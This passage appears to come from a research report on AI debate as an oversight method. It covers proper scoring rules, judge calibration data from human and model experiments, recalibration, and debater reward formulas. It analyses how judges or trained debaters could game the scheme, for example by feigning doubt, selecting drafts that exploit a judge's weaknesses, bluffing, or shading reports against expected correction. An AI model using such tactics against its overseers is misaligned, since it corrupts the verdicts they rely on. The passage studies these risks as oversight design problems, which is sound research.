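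Paying for accuracy loses its advantage once the judge leans one way. At 90%, a further round that moves the judge to either 82% or 98% leaves the favourite unchanged, so a judge paid for accuracy gains nothing by reading it. A judge paid by the Brier score gains 0.0064 on average. A V-shaped rule with its tip at 90%, equivalent to offering the judge a bet at nine-to-one odds, would raise the gain to 0.044, but it would give weak incentives at 50%. Li and colleagues also show that the Brier score is a reasonable choice for a designer who doesn't know where to put the tip. In the worst case, no bounded rule chosen without knowing the prior improves on it by more than a constant factor, although their proof allows that factor to be as large as 32.

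As shown above, rewarding accuracy alone gives the judge no reason to get the margin right, but this is easy to fix. Li and colleagues point out that adding even a very small share of a strictly proper rule makes the combined rule strictly proper. A developer could base 95% of the reward on accuracy and 5% on the Brier score, and an honest report would again be the only best one, though the incentive to get the margin right would be weak.

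Debates run over several rounds, and the best incentives shift as the judge's credence changes. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) studies a forecaster who privately searches for an informative piece of evidence over several periods. A fixed scoring rule applied to one final report can sustain as much effort as any scheme that also depends on the timing of reports if any one of three conditions holds: the forecaster's credence stays constant until the evidence arrives, the evidence settles the question, or the evidence can only point one way. Outside these cases, richer schemes sometimes do better. Evidence in a debate often fails all three conditions, since a quotation may favour either side without settling the question. Scoring a judge only once at the end may therefore encourage less careful reading than a richer scheme would. The richer scheme must not simply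 give larger rewards for later reports, because the forecaster could then idle for a while and invent a finding.

The best proper scoring rule can also depend on how the evidence arrives. Chen and Yu find the Brier score best when the forecaster gathers a great many small pieces of evidence, and the log score best when the forecaster estimates a coin's bias from repeated flips. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also uses coin flips, but charges the forecaster a fixed price for each one and ranks proper rules by the error that remains when the forecaster chooses to stop. A debate judge who pays 0.05 per round faces a similar choice, except that coin flips are independent, while debaters respond to each other.

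When a judge must assess many claims at once, adding up separate scores can leave hardly any reward for effort. Li and colleagues get better results by letting the forecaster study everything and then choose which item to be scored on. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* that when forecasters can decide how much effort to put into each task, one of two simple rules always comes within a constant factor of the best. One adds up the separate scores and cuts off the total at fixed limits, and the other gives the full reward if the reports pass a threshold and nothing otherwise.

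### Prizes for the best judge

Everything so far assumes that the judge wants the highest expected score, but a prize for coming first rewards beating the others instead. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, illustrate this with two forecasters whose credences in an event are 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first scores higher only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. If the first forecaster reports 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

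Real competitors reason this way. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results told the organisers that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries. He then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. The contest has finitely many possible results but a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. They instead draw the winner by lottery, with chances that depend on the scores. For two forecasters, each one's chance can be a half plus half of the difference between their scores, where a score is one minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The forecaster who believes 80% now has a 50.5% chance of winning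 with an honest report and a 49.4% chance after reporting 95%. However, the result of a contest over a single question is almost entirely luck. For independent questions, they propose holding a separate lottery on each one and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the probability that the best forecaster wins the prize approaches one.

Michael and colleagues told their judges to maximise their average score, displayed the averages on a leaderboard, and paid the judges by the hour regardless of score. A judge who followed the instruction had every reason to be honest. But a judge who wanted to finish first and was trailing near the end had a reason to gamble on extreme reports, although the log score can penalise a wrong one very heavily. The ranking was also only a rough guide to skill, because the judges read different debates. Gneiting and Raftery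 warn that average scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same cases.

### Judges who dislike risk

Paying a judge in money can reward a dishonest report. Suppose an experimenter pays one minus the Brier score in some currency, and the judge values a payment at its square root, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A judge with a credence of 70% would then do best by reporting about 65%. Moving the report towards 50% narrows the gap between the two possible payments, and this judge will accept a lower average payment in return.

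The standard remedy is to pay forecasters with a chance of winning a fixed prize. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) draw a random number and award the prize if the forecaster's error is smaller than that number. Suppose the error is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, and the number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A judge who believes the probability is 70% then has a 79% chance of the prize after reporting 70% and a 75% chance after reporting 90%. Because there are only two possible payments, attitudes to risk no longer matter, and anyone who wants the prize should report honestly. The log score is unbounded, so an experimenter would have to clip it before converting it into a chance of winning. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under the lottery than under the ordinary Brier payment.

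Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Belief Elicitation* (2020), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson told participants clearly how the lottery worked, but more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. People were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the lottery's figures. The published version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), adds that most people failed to pick the supposedly best option even when they chose directly among the lotteries. The false reports tended towards the centre of the scale. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms this bias, but it reanalyses the original data rather than testing new participants.

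The arithmetic suggests how people might go wrong. If a judge who is 70% confident that A is right reports 50%, the chance of the prize rises by 24 points if A is wrong and falls by only 16 points if A is right. A judge who compares only those two changes might report 50%, overlooking that A is probably right. The honest report raises the overall chance of the prize by only 4 points, so the judge gains little by working through the calculation. Judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues saw a live display of their possible scores, which might have invited similar mistakes. However, they saw log scores and had no prize money at stake, so the finding may not carry over.

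### A stake in the verdict

A judge's other interests can also distort the report, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose the experimenter subtracts the Brier score from a judge's pay, and the judge also gains k times the probability reported for A, perhaps because a friend's company sells the software under debate. The judge's best report is then q + k/2, where q is the judge's credence in A. With a credence of 70% and k equal to 0.2, the judge reports 80%.

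Even a tiny stake in the outcome shifts the judge's report a little, because the expected Brier penalty grows with the square of the distortion and is almost zero for the smallest distortions. Multiplying the score by ten cuts the shift to a tenth but doesn't eliminate it. A stake that depends on a threshold can do more damage. Suppose the user will install the repair if the judge reports 90%, and the judge profits from the installation. A judge who believes the probability is 85% can report 90% and raise the expected penalty by only 0.0025.

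### Credences that the debaters can see

In the protocol of Michael and colleagues, judges state a probability at every turn, and the debaters see it before they write their next arguments. Only the final probability counts towards the judge's score. Michael and colleagues nevertheless claim that judges have no reason to misreport their earlier probabilities, on the grounds that the scoring rule is also strictly proper at the intermediate turns.

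That argument shows that honesty would be best if the debate ended at that turn and the experimenter scored the report. When the debate goes on, the report itself isn't scored, and it affects the judge's score only by influencing the debaters. The theory of scoring rules usually leaves such effects out. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), which studies forecasts that influence the events they predict, reserves the term "strictly proper" for cases without that influence. A judge's interim report can change the evidence available for the final verdict, though not which answer is correct.

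Suppose a judge is 90% sure of A. If the judge reports this, B's debater may give up and write something perfunctory, making the next round worth only 0.02 bits. If the judge reports 60%, both debaters may look harder for decisive quotations, making the round worth 0.10 bits. (These values are invented.) The charge for the round is 0.05 bits, so the honest judge should stop, while a judge who reported 60% should continue and expects a net gain of 0.05 bits. The false report does not itself lower the judge's score, so any difference in how the debaters respond is enough to create a motive for misreporting.

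The motive can also favour honesty. Michael and colleagues let judges talk to the debaters because, in their pilots, debaters without this contact couldn't tell whether they had answered a point, and nobody addressed the judges' basic confusions. A judge who feigns doubt may get a round of arguments about something already settled. B's debater may also try harder on learning that the judge is at 90%, since the debaters' own scores depend on the judge's final probability. Honesty may well be best in most debates, but this depends on how debaters behave, and the scoring rule does not guarantee it.

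Any such distortion would also affect the calibration results. Michael and colleagues plotted calibration using the probabilities from every turn, to have more data in each confidence bin. A judge who understated their confidence to keep the debaters working would look underconfident on that plot, even if their beliefs were perfectly calibrated.

Scoring every interim report would reduce the judge's incentive to feign doubt. If each report counted at full weight, the judge in the example would lose 0.33 bits of expected score by reporting 60% instead of 90%, far more than the extra evidence is worth. Reporting 85% would lose only 0.016 bits, though, so slight shading could still be worthwhile. An experimenter could remove the incentive by hiding the probabilities from the debaters, but the debaters would then lose the guidance those probabilities provide. As a compromise, the judge could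 record a private probability for scoring and give the debaters only questions and comments. The judge could still feign doubt in the comments, but the recorded probabilities would be used only for scoring.

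## How accurate and calibrated judges' probabilities have been

A scoring rule can give a judge reason to report its credence honestly, but an honest credence can still be badly wrong. Experiments on questions with known answers show how often this happens. Many have measured judges' accuracy, but fewer have collected the confidence figures needed to measure calibration.

### Stories the judges had not read

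In 2023 Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions in which a human judged arguments about short science fiction stories. People argued in 250 of the sessions and GPT-4 in the other 163. Most readers who had 45 seconds with the story answered the questions wrong, while all readers with unlimited time answered them right. The judges saw only what the debaters quoted, which in the human debates was 3.5% of the story on average.

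| Who argued | Sessions | Accuracy | ECE | Average score | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 | 2.7 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 | 4.0 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 | 3.8 |
| One copy of GPT-4 (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 | 4.2 |

The score is the log score minus a penalty of 0.05 for each time the judge continued. A judge who reported 50% at the start and stopped would score −1, so by this measure only the human debates were worth the judges' time.

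The length penalty explains only part of the poor scores. Over four rounds of human consultancy it comes to at most 0.20 bits, so without it the judges would still have averaged −1.04 or worse. They picked the right answer 74% of the time, and would have averaged −0.83 if they had reported 74% for their favoured answer in every session. They scored below even the −1 they would have got by always reporting 50%, because they were sometimes very confident in a wrong answer, which the log score penalises heavily. Judges of human debate also scored worse than if they had always reported their accuracy. Without the length penalty they averaged −0.76 at best, whereas reporting 84% for their favoured answer in every debate would have averaged −0.63.

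Judges' probabilities were least reliable at the top of the scale. Judges were overconfident between 90% and 100% in all four conditions, including human debates, where their most confident verdicts were right only 88% of the time. Below 90%, they were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. The overconfidence above 90% is a problem for users with high stakes, who act only on very confident verdicts.

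Small samples inflate these ECE figures. If a perfectly calibrated judge gave 96 verdicts, spread evenly over five confidence bins between 50% and 100%, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.07. With 154 verdicts, it would still be about 0.06. Sample size doesn't fully explain either figure from the human sessions, but the 0.06 difference between them is suggestive rather than conclusive.

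The comparison between debate and consultancy also had imperfect controls. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers developed the consultancy condition only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the participants changed over those months. Some sessions shared a story or even a question, but the significance test for the ten-point gap in accuracy (p = 0.04) treats all sessions as independent. The researchers ran partial checks for these problems. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of a university debate team and six of the researchers, so they were not typical users.

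Better judging might have prevented some of the mistakes. Judges ended some debates too early, and in 38% of the human debates they got wrong, they missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence (a debate could have several such faults). The researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were arguable and some official answers were wrong. The two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates, but selecting the best performers afterwards inflates their apparent accuracy.

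### Judges with opinions of their own

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on a subject about which people already had firm opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to decide whether specific claims about the disease were true. In each session, either two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds, citing sources, or a single copy argued for an assigned answer. Judges could ask questions, and gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the session. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

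| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

A judge who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. Before reading anything, the judges were right more than 60% of the time but still scored worse than 0.25. Their score was slightly below 0.25 after debate and far above it after consultancy.

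Higher accuracy explains about half of debate's improvement in Brier score. A judge who is right 63.2% of the time and always reports 63.2% confidence would score 0.233, and one who does the same at 70.1% would score 0.210. That accounts for 0.023 of the observed 0.041 improvement, and the rest came from confidence that better matched the judges' correctness. Consultancy worsened the Brier score by 0.069, almost entirely because judges' confidence matched their correctness less well. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, which alone would have worsened the score by 0.003.

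When judges started with the right answer and a consultant then argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer in only 49.3% of 140 sessions. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0 points with a consultant and 9.9 points with a debate. Judges were still overconfident after debates, and in both conditions they were most overconfident when they reported more than 80% confidence.

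Some judges reported a confidence of 40 or less in the answer they had just chosen, yet the published rates imply that about 52% of those answers were right at the start. These judges seem to have used low numbers to mean "I'm unsure", but the Brier score treats a right answer given at 20 as a serious error. This affected fewer than one session in ten, so it can't explain the difference between debate and consultancy, but it makes the comparison of these Brier scores with 0.25 less exact. The 896 sessions also came from only 68 people, so all the averages are less certain than they would be with 896 independent sessions.

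Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one session to avoid repeated judging. Their human experiments had 507 participants, counting those in group conditions, and used topics on which most people have weak opinions, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Participants first chose between a true and a false general belief about the topic, so that the researchers could balance the two groups. Participants then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence before and after the session.

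| | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |

Consultancy raised confidence by 16 points without improving accuracy. Debate raised both, and accuracy rose more. The ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy that remains after debate isn't strictly a calibration error, because these ratings aren't true probabilities. But Rahman and colleagues found the same contrast between debate and consultancy.

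Debate raised the accuracy of judges with a false general belief from 20.0% to 44.4%. This was the largest gain of any single-judge group in the experiment, but their accuracy was still below chance, and they finished with an average confidence of 69.6. Judges with a true general belief finished at 70.2% accuracy and a slightly lower average confidence of 66.2, so a user who saw only the confidence ratings could not have told the two groups apart.

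In the pooled debate data, judges were more accurate when they were more confident. They were right 61.3% of the time overall, 74.0% when their confidence was at least 75, and 75.0% when it was at least 85. Only 27.6% of judgments reached the higher threshold. Michael and colleagues' judges did better at the top of the scale, perhaps because they learned the correct answer after every debate and could adjust, while these participants judged only once.

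Discussing the debate with other people did not improve participants' accuracy. Groups of two to four talked for up to ten minutes about what they had read. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

### Getting a probability out of a model

An experimenter can ask a model judge to state its probability, read it from the model's token probabilities, or ask for a verdict many times and count how often the judge picks each side. These methods can give different probabilities for the same debate.

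Asking the judge for a probability is the simplest method and works with any model. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and nothing in the method ensures that answers given "80%" are right 80% of the time. The number may reflect how people usually write about confidence or what the prompt seems to call for.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the judge must answer "A" or "B", and the model gives "A" 56%, "B" 14%, and other tokens, such as "The", the remaining 30%. Dividing A's 56% by the 70% total for the two answers gives A a probability of 80%. Carro and colleagues measured the beliefs of three small open models in a similar way, from the log-odds of preferring one statement over the other. They tested the debaters' arguments in both orders, because a model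 can favour whichever answer comes first. If A gets 80% when its case comes first and 60% when it comes second, averaging the log-odds gives 71%.

The method works poorly when the judge reasons before answering. Suppose 70% of the judge's possible lines of reasoning end in A and the rest end in B. Once the judge has written "so the evidence favours A", it may give "A" a probability of 99%. That number measures how well the answer follows from the reasoning, not how likely A is to be correct. Averaging the probability of "A" over many separate lines of reasoning would give about 70%.

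Training can also distort token probabilities. If a developer rewards a model whenever its sampled answer is correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by always giving the likelier answer, which is the same problem that the linear scoring rule had earlier. Such training therefore pushes token probabilities towards 0 and 1, even when the model has grounds for only 70%.

Repeated sampling needs only the verdicts, so it also works when the provider hides the token probabilities, but its precision depends on the number of samples. If a judge would vote for A 70% of the time in the long run, A's share of the votes has a standard deviation of 16 points with eight votes and 5 points with 100. If all eight votes went to A, the estimated probability would be 100%, and the log score would be minus infinity if A were wrong. Adding one imaginary vote to each side avoids this by lowering the estimate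 to 90%.

The share also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is. For a single-token verdict, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, which turns 70% into 84%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its most likely token, so the votes are nearly always unanimous. Agreement among samples cannot reveal a mistake they all make, as with several judges who share a transcript.

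### Models as judges

Early results with model judges depended on what the judge could see. In one of two 2024 experiments that Carro and colleagues review, Khan and colleagues hid the source text from the judge, as Michael and colleagues had done. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy further. In the other, Kenton and colleagues included tasks with no hidden text. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and accuracy could fall when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

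Model judges bring their own knowledge to a debate, which makes their calibration difficult to study. Carro and colleagues asked about real technology, and most of the commercial models they tested answered about 85% or more of the questions correctly before reading any of the debate. To create judges that started out wrong, they also wrote a true or a false general belief into the model's instructions. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4, which stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

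| Belief in the instructions | Debates judged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| True | 198 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 86.6 | 82.2 |
| False | 198 | 13.1% | 8.1% | 82.8 | 79.9 |

The confidence before the debate looks well calibrated in the first row, but it is almost the same in the other rows, where accuracy ranges from 8% to 93%. After a debate, the model with a false belief was right about one time in twelve but still reported a confidence of about 80. Part of this is surely role-play, because the instructions asked the model to answer from the assigned point of view, though they also asked it to revise that view if the debate gave strong reasons. The confidence may be that of the character the model was playing, and a user could not tell this from the number.

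When its instructions contained a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, and its confidence fell from 94 to 88. This narrowed the gap between them, but its confidence was still about 68 points above its accuracy. When the instructions contained no belief, the average confidence of the four commercial models other than Claude Sonnet 4 changed by less than one point, although GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by more than five points. Users can't identify which debates were informative from stated confidence that hardly changes.

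Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges, and gave some of them the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. The models with these personas were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The model judges answered only "true" or "false", so the comparison covers only accuracy.

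The most careful recent evidence on weak judges of stronger models also consists of binary verdicts. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the judge could see the whole problem when deciding whether a solution was correct, across 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. A verdict's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision (how often it is right when given) and its recall (the share of cases deserving it that receive it). If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who always says "correct" has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 42%, because it never catches a faulty solution.

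| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% and 65% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
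| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from faulty ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the reviewed correct verdicts when a critic took part. In the other two, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of such verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Both conditions failed in both unsuccessful pairings, so the five pairings can't show which matters more.

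Where debate helped, the judges' macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A probability from such a judge would probably be more informative about the critic's reliability than about any independent insight of the judge's. It could still be useful if it reflected how often this critic is right.

Binary verdicts may also have hidden some of the effect of rebuttals in this experiment. In the successful pairings, judges who read the full debate and judges who read only the opening statements agreed on 94% to 99% of verdicts, so the researchers conclude that rebuttals add little when the judge gives its verdict. But a rebuttal that raised a judge's probability from 60% to 90% would leave the verdict unchanged and count as having no effect, even though it would lead a user whose threshold for acting is 80% to act.

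The experiments differ a good deal in what they can show about probabilities.

| Experiment | Judges | What each judge gave | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | A probability at every turn | Accuracy, log score with a length charge, ECE |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | A verdict and a confidence | Accuracy, Brier score, calibration curves |
| Rahman and colleagues | Models | A verdict | Accuracy |
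| Carro and colleagues | People and models | A choice and a confidence | Accuracy, average confidence |
| Elasky and colleagues | Models | A verdict | Macro-F1 |

The evidence that debate improves calibration comes from human judges. The confidence ratings that Carro and colleagues collected from model judges give more reason to doubt those judges' calibration than to trust it.

### Correcting a judge on labelled cases

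A miscalibrated judge can still be useful if its errors are regular. A developer can recalibrate it by collecting verdicts on questions with known answers, working out how often the judge was right at each level of confidence, and replacing the stated probabilities with those frequencies.

The simplest form of recalibration is a lookup table, in which a stated 95% becomes 88%. It needs many verdicts at each confidence level. If judges who state 95% are right 88% of the time, 50 such verdicts would estimate that rate to within about 9 points, and getting within 2 points would take about 1,000.

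A formula needs fewer cases because they all help to fit the same curve. One common formula multiplies the judge's log-odds by a constant. A constant of about 0.68 turns 95% into 88%, 99% into 96%, and 80% into 72%. Lowering 80% to 72% would be a mistake for the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, because their judges were *under*confident below 90%. A curve that raises middling probabilities and lowers the highest ones would fit better, but would need more labelled debates.

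Recalibration can remove calibration error, but it can't make a judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the consultancy sessions of Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges ended with 60.0% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.335. The crudest correction, replacing every stated confidence with 60%, would lower the Brier score to 0.24. But every verdict would then have the same confidence, so a developer couldn't use it to choose which verdicts to trust. To do better, the developer needs a judge whose confidence is at least somewhat higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

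The developer should score the judge on the probability it reported, not the corrected one. Otherwise, a judge that knows 95% will be corrected to 88% has an incentive to report 95% when it believes 88%. If the judge has instead learned to lower its own estimates and reports 88%, the correction would make an accurate number too low.

### Training a judge on its score

A developer can train a judge model to give better probabilities instead of correcting them afterwards. The model reads a debate on a question with a known answer, reasons about it and states a probability that answer A is correct. The developer then trains it by reinforcement learning, with one minus the Brier score as the reward. The model maximizes its average reward by reporting how often A is correct among debates that look the same to it.

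The training signal is noisy. Suppose the right report is 70% and the model is choosing between 70% and 90%. In the seven debates out of ten where A is correct, 90% scores 0.08 higher. In the other three, 70% scores 0.32 higher. On average, 70% is better by only 0.04, but the standard deviation of the difference in a single debate is 0.18. The developer would need about 80 such debates for the honest report's average advantage to reach two standard errors.

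A judge can also improve its score without judging more accurately. An initially overconfident model gains quickly by moving all its reported probabilities towards its average accuracy, but further progress is slow. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70%, with calibrated reports throughout, improves the Brier score by only 0.03. As with human judges, adding a reward for accuracy would strengthen the incentive to read debates well.

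Rewarding a judge both for naming the correct answer and for the accuracy of its stated probability is safe with the Brier score but not always with the log score. Suppose the judge's credences in three answers are 40%, 35% and 25%. The judge names one answer, states the probability that it is correct, and receives 1 for a correct choice plus a score for that probability. If the score is minus the squared error, naming an answer with credence q has an expected reward of q², so the judge should name the likeliest one. With the log score (base 2), the expected reward is −0.571 for naming the 40% answer and −0.561 for naming the 25% one. The judge would do better to name the least likely answer and say it is probably wrong, because the judge is more certain about whether that answer is correct. The problem disappears when there are only two answers, because the judge is equally uncertain about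 both.

Rahman et al., Carro et al. and Elasky et al. all used judge models without training them further, so their results do not show how well a judge trained with a proper scoring rule would do. The closest comparison is Michael et al.'s human judges, who saw their log scores and the correct answers after each debate but were still overconfident when they gave the highest probabilities.

### Judges facing better persuaders

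Recalibration and training both rely on past debates to predict future ones. If the debaters become more persuasive, verdicts of 90% may no longer be correct as often as they were.

Michael and colleagues' experiment with human and GPT-4 consultants shows how large the change can be. Judges rejected 87% of the wrong answers that GPT-4 argued for, but only 60% of those that people argued for. When the consultant was honest, judges accepted GPT-4's answer 74% of the time and, as the overall accuracy implies, a person's answer about 88% of the time. Since half of the consultants were honest, judges who sided with GPT-4 were right about 85% of the time (74 out of 87), and those who sided with a person were right about 69% of the time (88 out of 128). A developer who had recalibrated the judges on GPT-4 would have overestimated by 16 points how often they were right when they agreed with a human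 consultant.

In debate, the change went the other way, with accuracy rising from 78% with GPT-4 debaters to 84% with human ones. ECE was also lower with the human debaters, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Probabilities corrected using debates between the weaker debaters would then have been too cautious for the stronger ones, which is usually the less harmful mistake. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, which is further reason for optimism.

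These results don't guarantee that the trend will continue. Michael and colleagues point out that their dishonest debaters may not have found the best strategies. A debater that trains against a particular judge can also search for that judge's weaknesses. Suppose the judge gives a wrong answer a probability of 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across different ways of arguing for it. A debater who can predict the judge's reaction and submits the most persuasive of ten drafts will raise that probability to about 45%. A judge who is calibrated on ordinary drafts may therefore not be calibrated on drafts selected this way. An honest opponent can select its best draft too, and whether the two effects cancel depends on how much each side can improve its case.

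A developer can check for this by mixing questions with known answers into every new batch of debates. If verdicts at a given confidence used to be right 88% of the time and are now right only 76% of the time, a hundred such verdicts will usually be enough to reveal the change. The check works only if the debaters can't tell which questions have known answers, and if their persuasive tricks work about equally well on those questions and on the rest. The second condition is harder to meet, because questions that people can already answer tend to be easier to judge than questions they need debate to answer.

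## How paying debaters by the judge's probability changes their play

Training pushes a debater towards whatever raises its reward, so the formula that turns the judge's verdict into a reward can change how the debater argues. Let p be the judge's final probability for the debater's answer. A winner-takes-all reward is 1 if p is above 50% and 0 if it is below. A linear reward rises at a constant rate as p increases. Michael and colleagues scored their debaters by log₂(p), and another option is the log-odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)).

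| Judge's final probability | Winner takes all | Linear (2p − 1) | Log | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.80 | −3.32 | −3.17 |
| 30% | 0 | −0.40 | −1.74 | −1.22 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.20 | −0.74 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 3.17 |

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a version of the linear payoff in the replies to *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020). The judge gives the two answers probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the debaters receive p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₁. When exactly one of the two answers must be right, this is the 2p − 1 in the table. If the debaters write their own answers, both might be right or both wrong, so the probabilities need not add up to 100%. If each debater received only its own probability, two debaters with compatible answers could get 0.8 each, and neither would have much reason to criticise the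 other. Under Kosoy's payoff, both would get zero, and either could gain as much by lowering the rival's probability as by raising its own.

abramdemski objected that two debaters who give the same answer get no training signal. Kosoy replied that a reward of zero, on a scale from −1 to 1, still leaves a learning algorithm looking for something better, but accepted that neither debater would then have a reason to find fault with the shared answer. Kosoy was also concerned that a judge who grew used to good answers would stop checking the arguments, and sketched a version with four AIs. Two of them write answers, after a coin toss that the judge can't see makes one the proponent and the other the opponent. The proponent earns the probability of its own answer and the opponent earns minus that amount. The other two AIs then debate the answers for p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₁. The judge doesn't know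 which answer came from the proponent, so has to read the debate.

### When the formula makes no difference

Suppose a debater knows that three possible speeches would leave the judge's probability for their side at 20%, 30% and 40%. The linear, log and log-odds payoffs all rank the third speech first, as does any payoff that always rises with that probability. The opponent ranks the speeches in the opposite order. If both debaters could predict the judge perfectly, they would therefore make the same moves under any of these payoffs. The winner-takes-all payoff differs because it gives the debater zero for all three speeches.

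The choice of reward formula starts to matter once debaters can't be sure how the judge will react, have to learn from small improvements, or can both gain from the same outcome.

### A gamble at 30%

Suppose the judge gives a debater's side a probability of 30%, and the debater could point to an ambiguous passage. Neither debater can predict how the judge will read it. The passage has a 40% chance of raising the probability to 60% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%, so the average is still 30%. The opponent's probability would go from 70% to either 40% or 90%.

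| Payoff | Trailing debater: leave it / try it | Leading debater: leave it / try it |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0 / 0.40 | 1 / 0.60 |
| Linear (2p − 1) | −0.40 / −0.40 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| Log | −1.74 / −2.29 | −0.51 / −0.62 |
| Log-odds | −1.22 / −1.67 | 1.22 / 1.67 |

Under winner-takes-all, the trailing debater would otherwise lose, so it takes the gamble. Kovařík and Carey expect something like this in AI debate, because human players who are losing at Go sometimes complicate the game on purpose. With the linear payoff, both debaters are indifferent to the gamble. With the log payoff, both would rather leave the passage alone, because the fall to a low probability reduces their payoff more than the rise increases it. With the log-odds payoff, the leading debater wants the gamble and the trailing debater avoids it, the reverse of winner-takes-all.

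Whether a developer should want debaters to take such gambles depends on what changes the judge's probability. If the passage is real evidence and the judge reads it correctly, a judge scored by the log rule gains 0.21 bits on average from seeing it, about four times the penalty Michael and colleagues set for another round. The log payoff would then give both debaters a reason to keep useful evidence from the judge. But the gamble could also be a bluff, such as accusing the opponent of misquoting without having checked, and then the swing in the judge's probability is noise. Each payoff rule treats the two cases alike. The linear payoff has the advantage that it neither encourages nor discourages risk for its own sake.

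A developer can also get the linear payoff from a binary reward by drawing the winner at random, so that the debater wins with probability p. The debater's expected reward is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so a debater that maximises its average reward argues exactly as it would if its reward were always p.

### Learning from small improvements

The random draw adds noise to the debater's reward. Suppose the judge assigns the debater's side a probability of 30% after one way of arguing and 40% after another. If the debater receives only wins and losses, it needs about 180 debates with each approach before the difference reaches two standard errors. If the developer uses the judge's reported probability as the reward, one debate with each could be enough, provided the judge gives the same number every time.

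Kenton and colleagues reduced the noise by paying each player its share of eight sampled votes. If a different way of arguing raised the judge's chance of voting for the debater from 30% to 40%, about 23 debates with each approach would be enough to detect the difference. A player's expected payoff rises in proportion to its chance of getting a vote, so the scheme is still winner-takes-all if the judge always votes for the side it thinks is more likely to be right.

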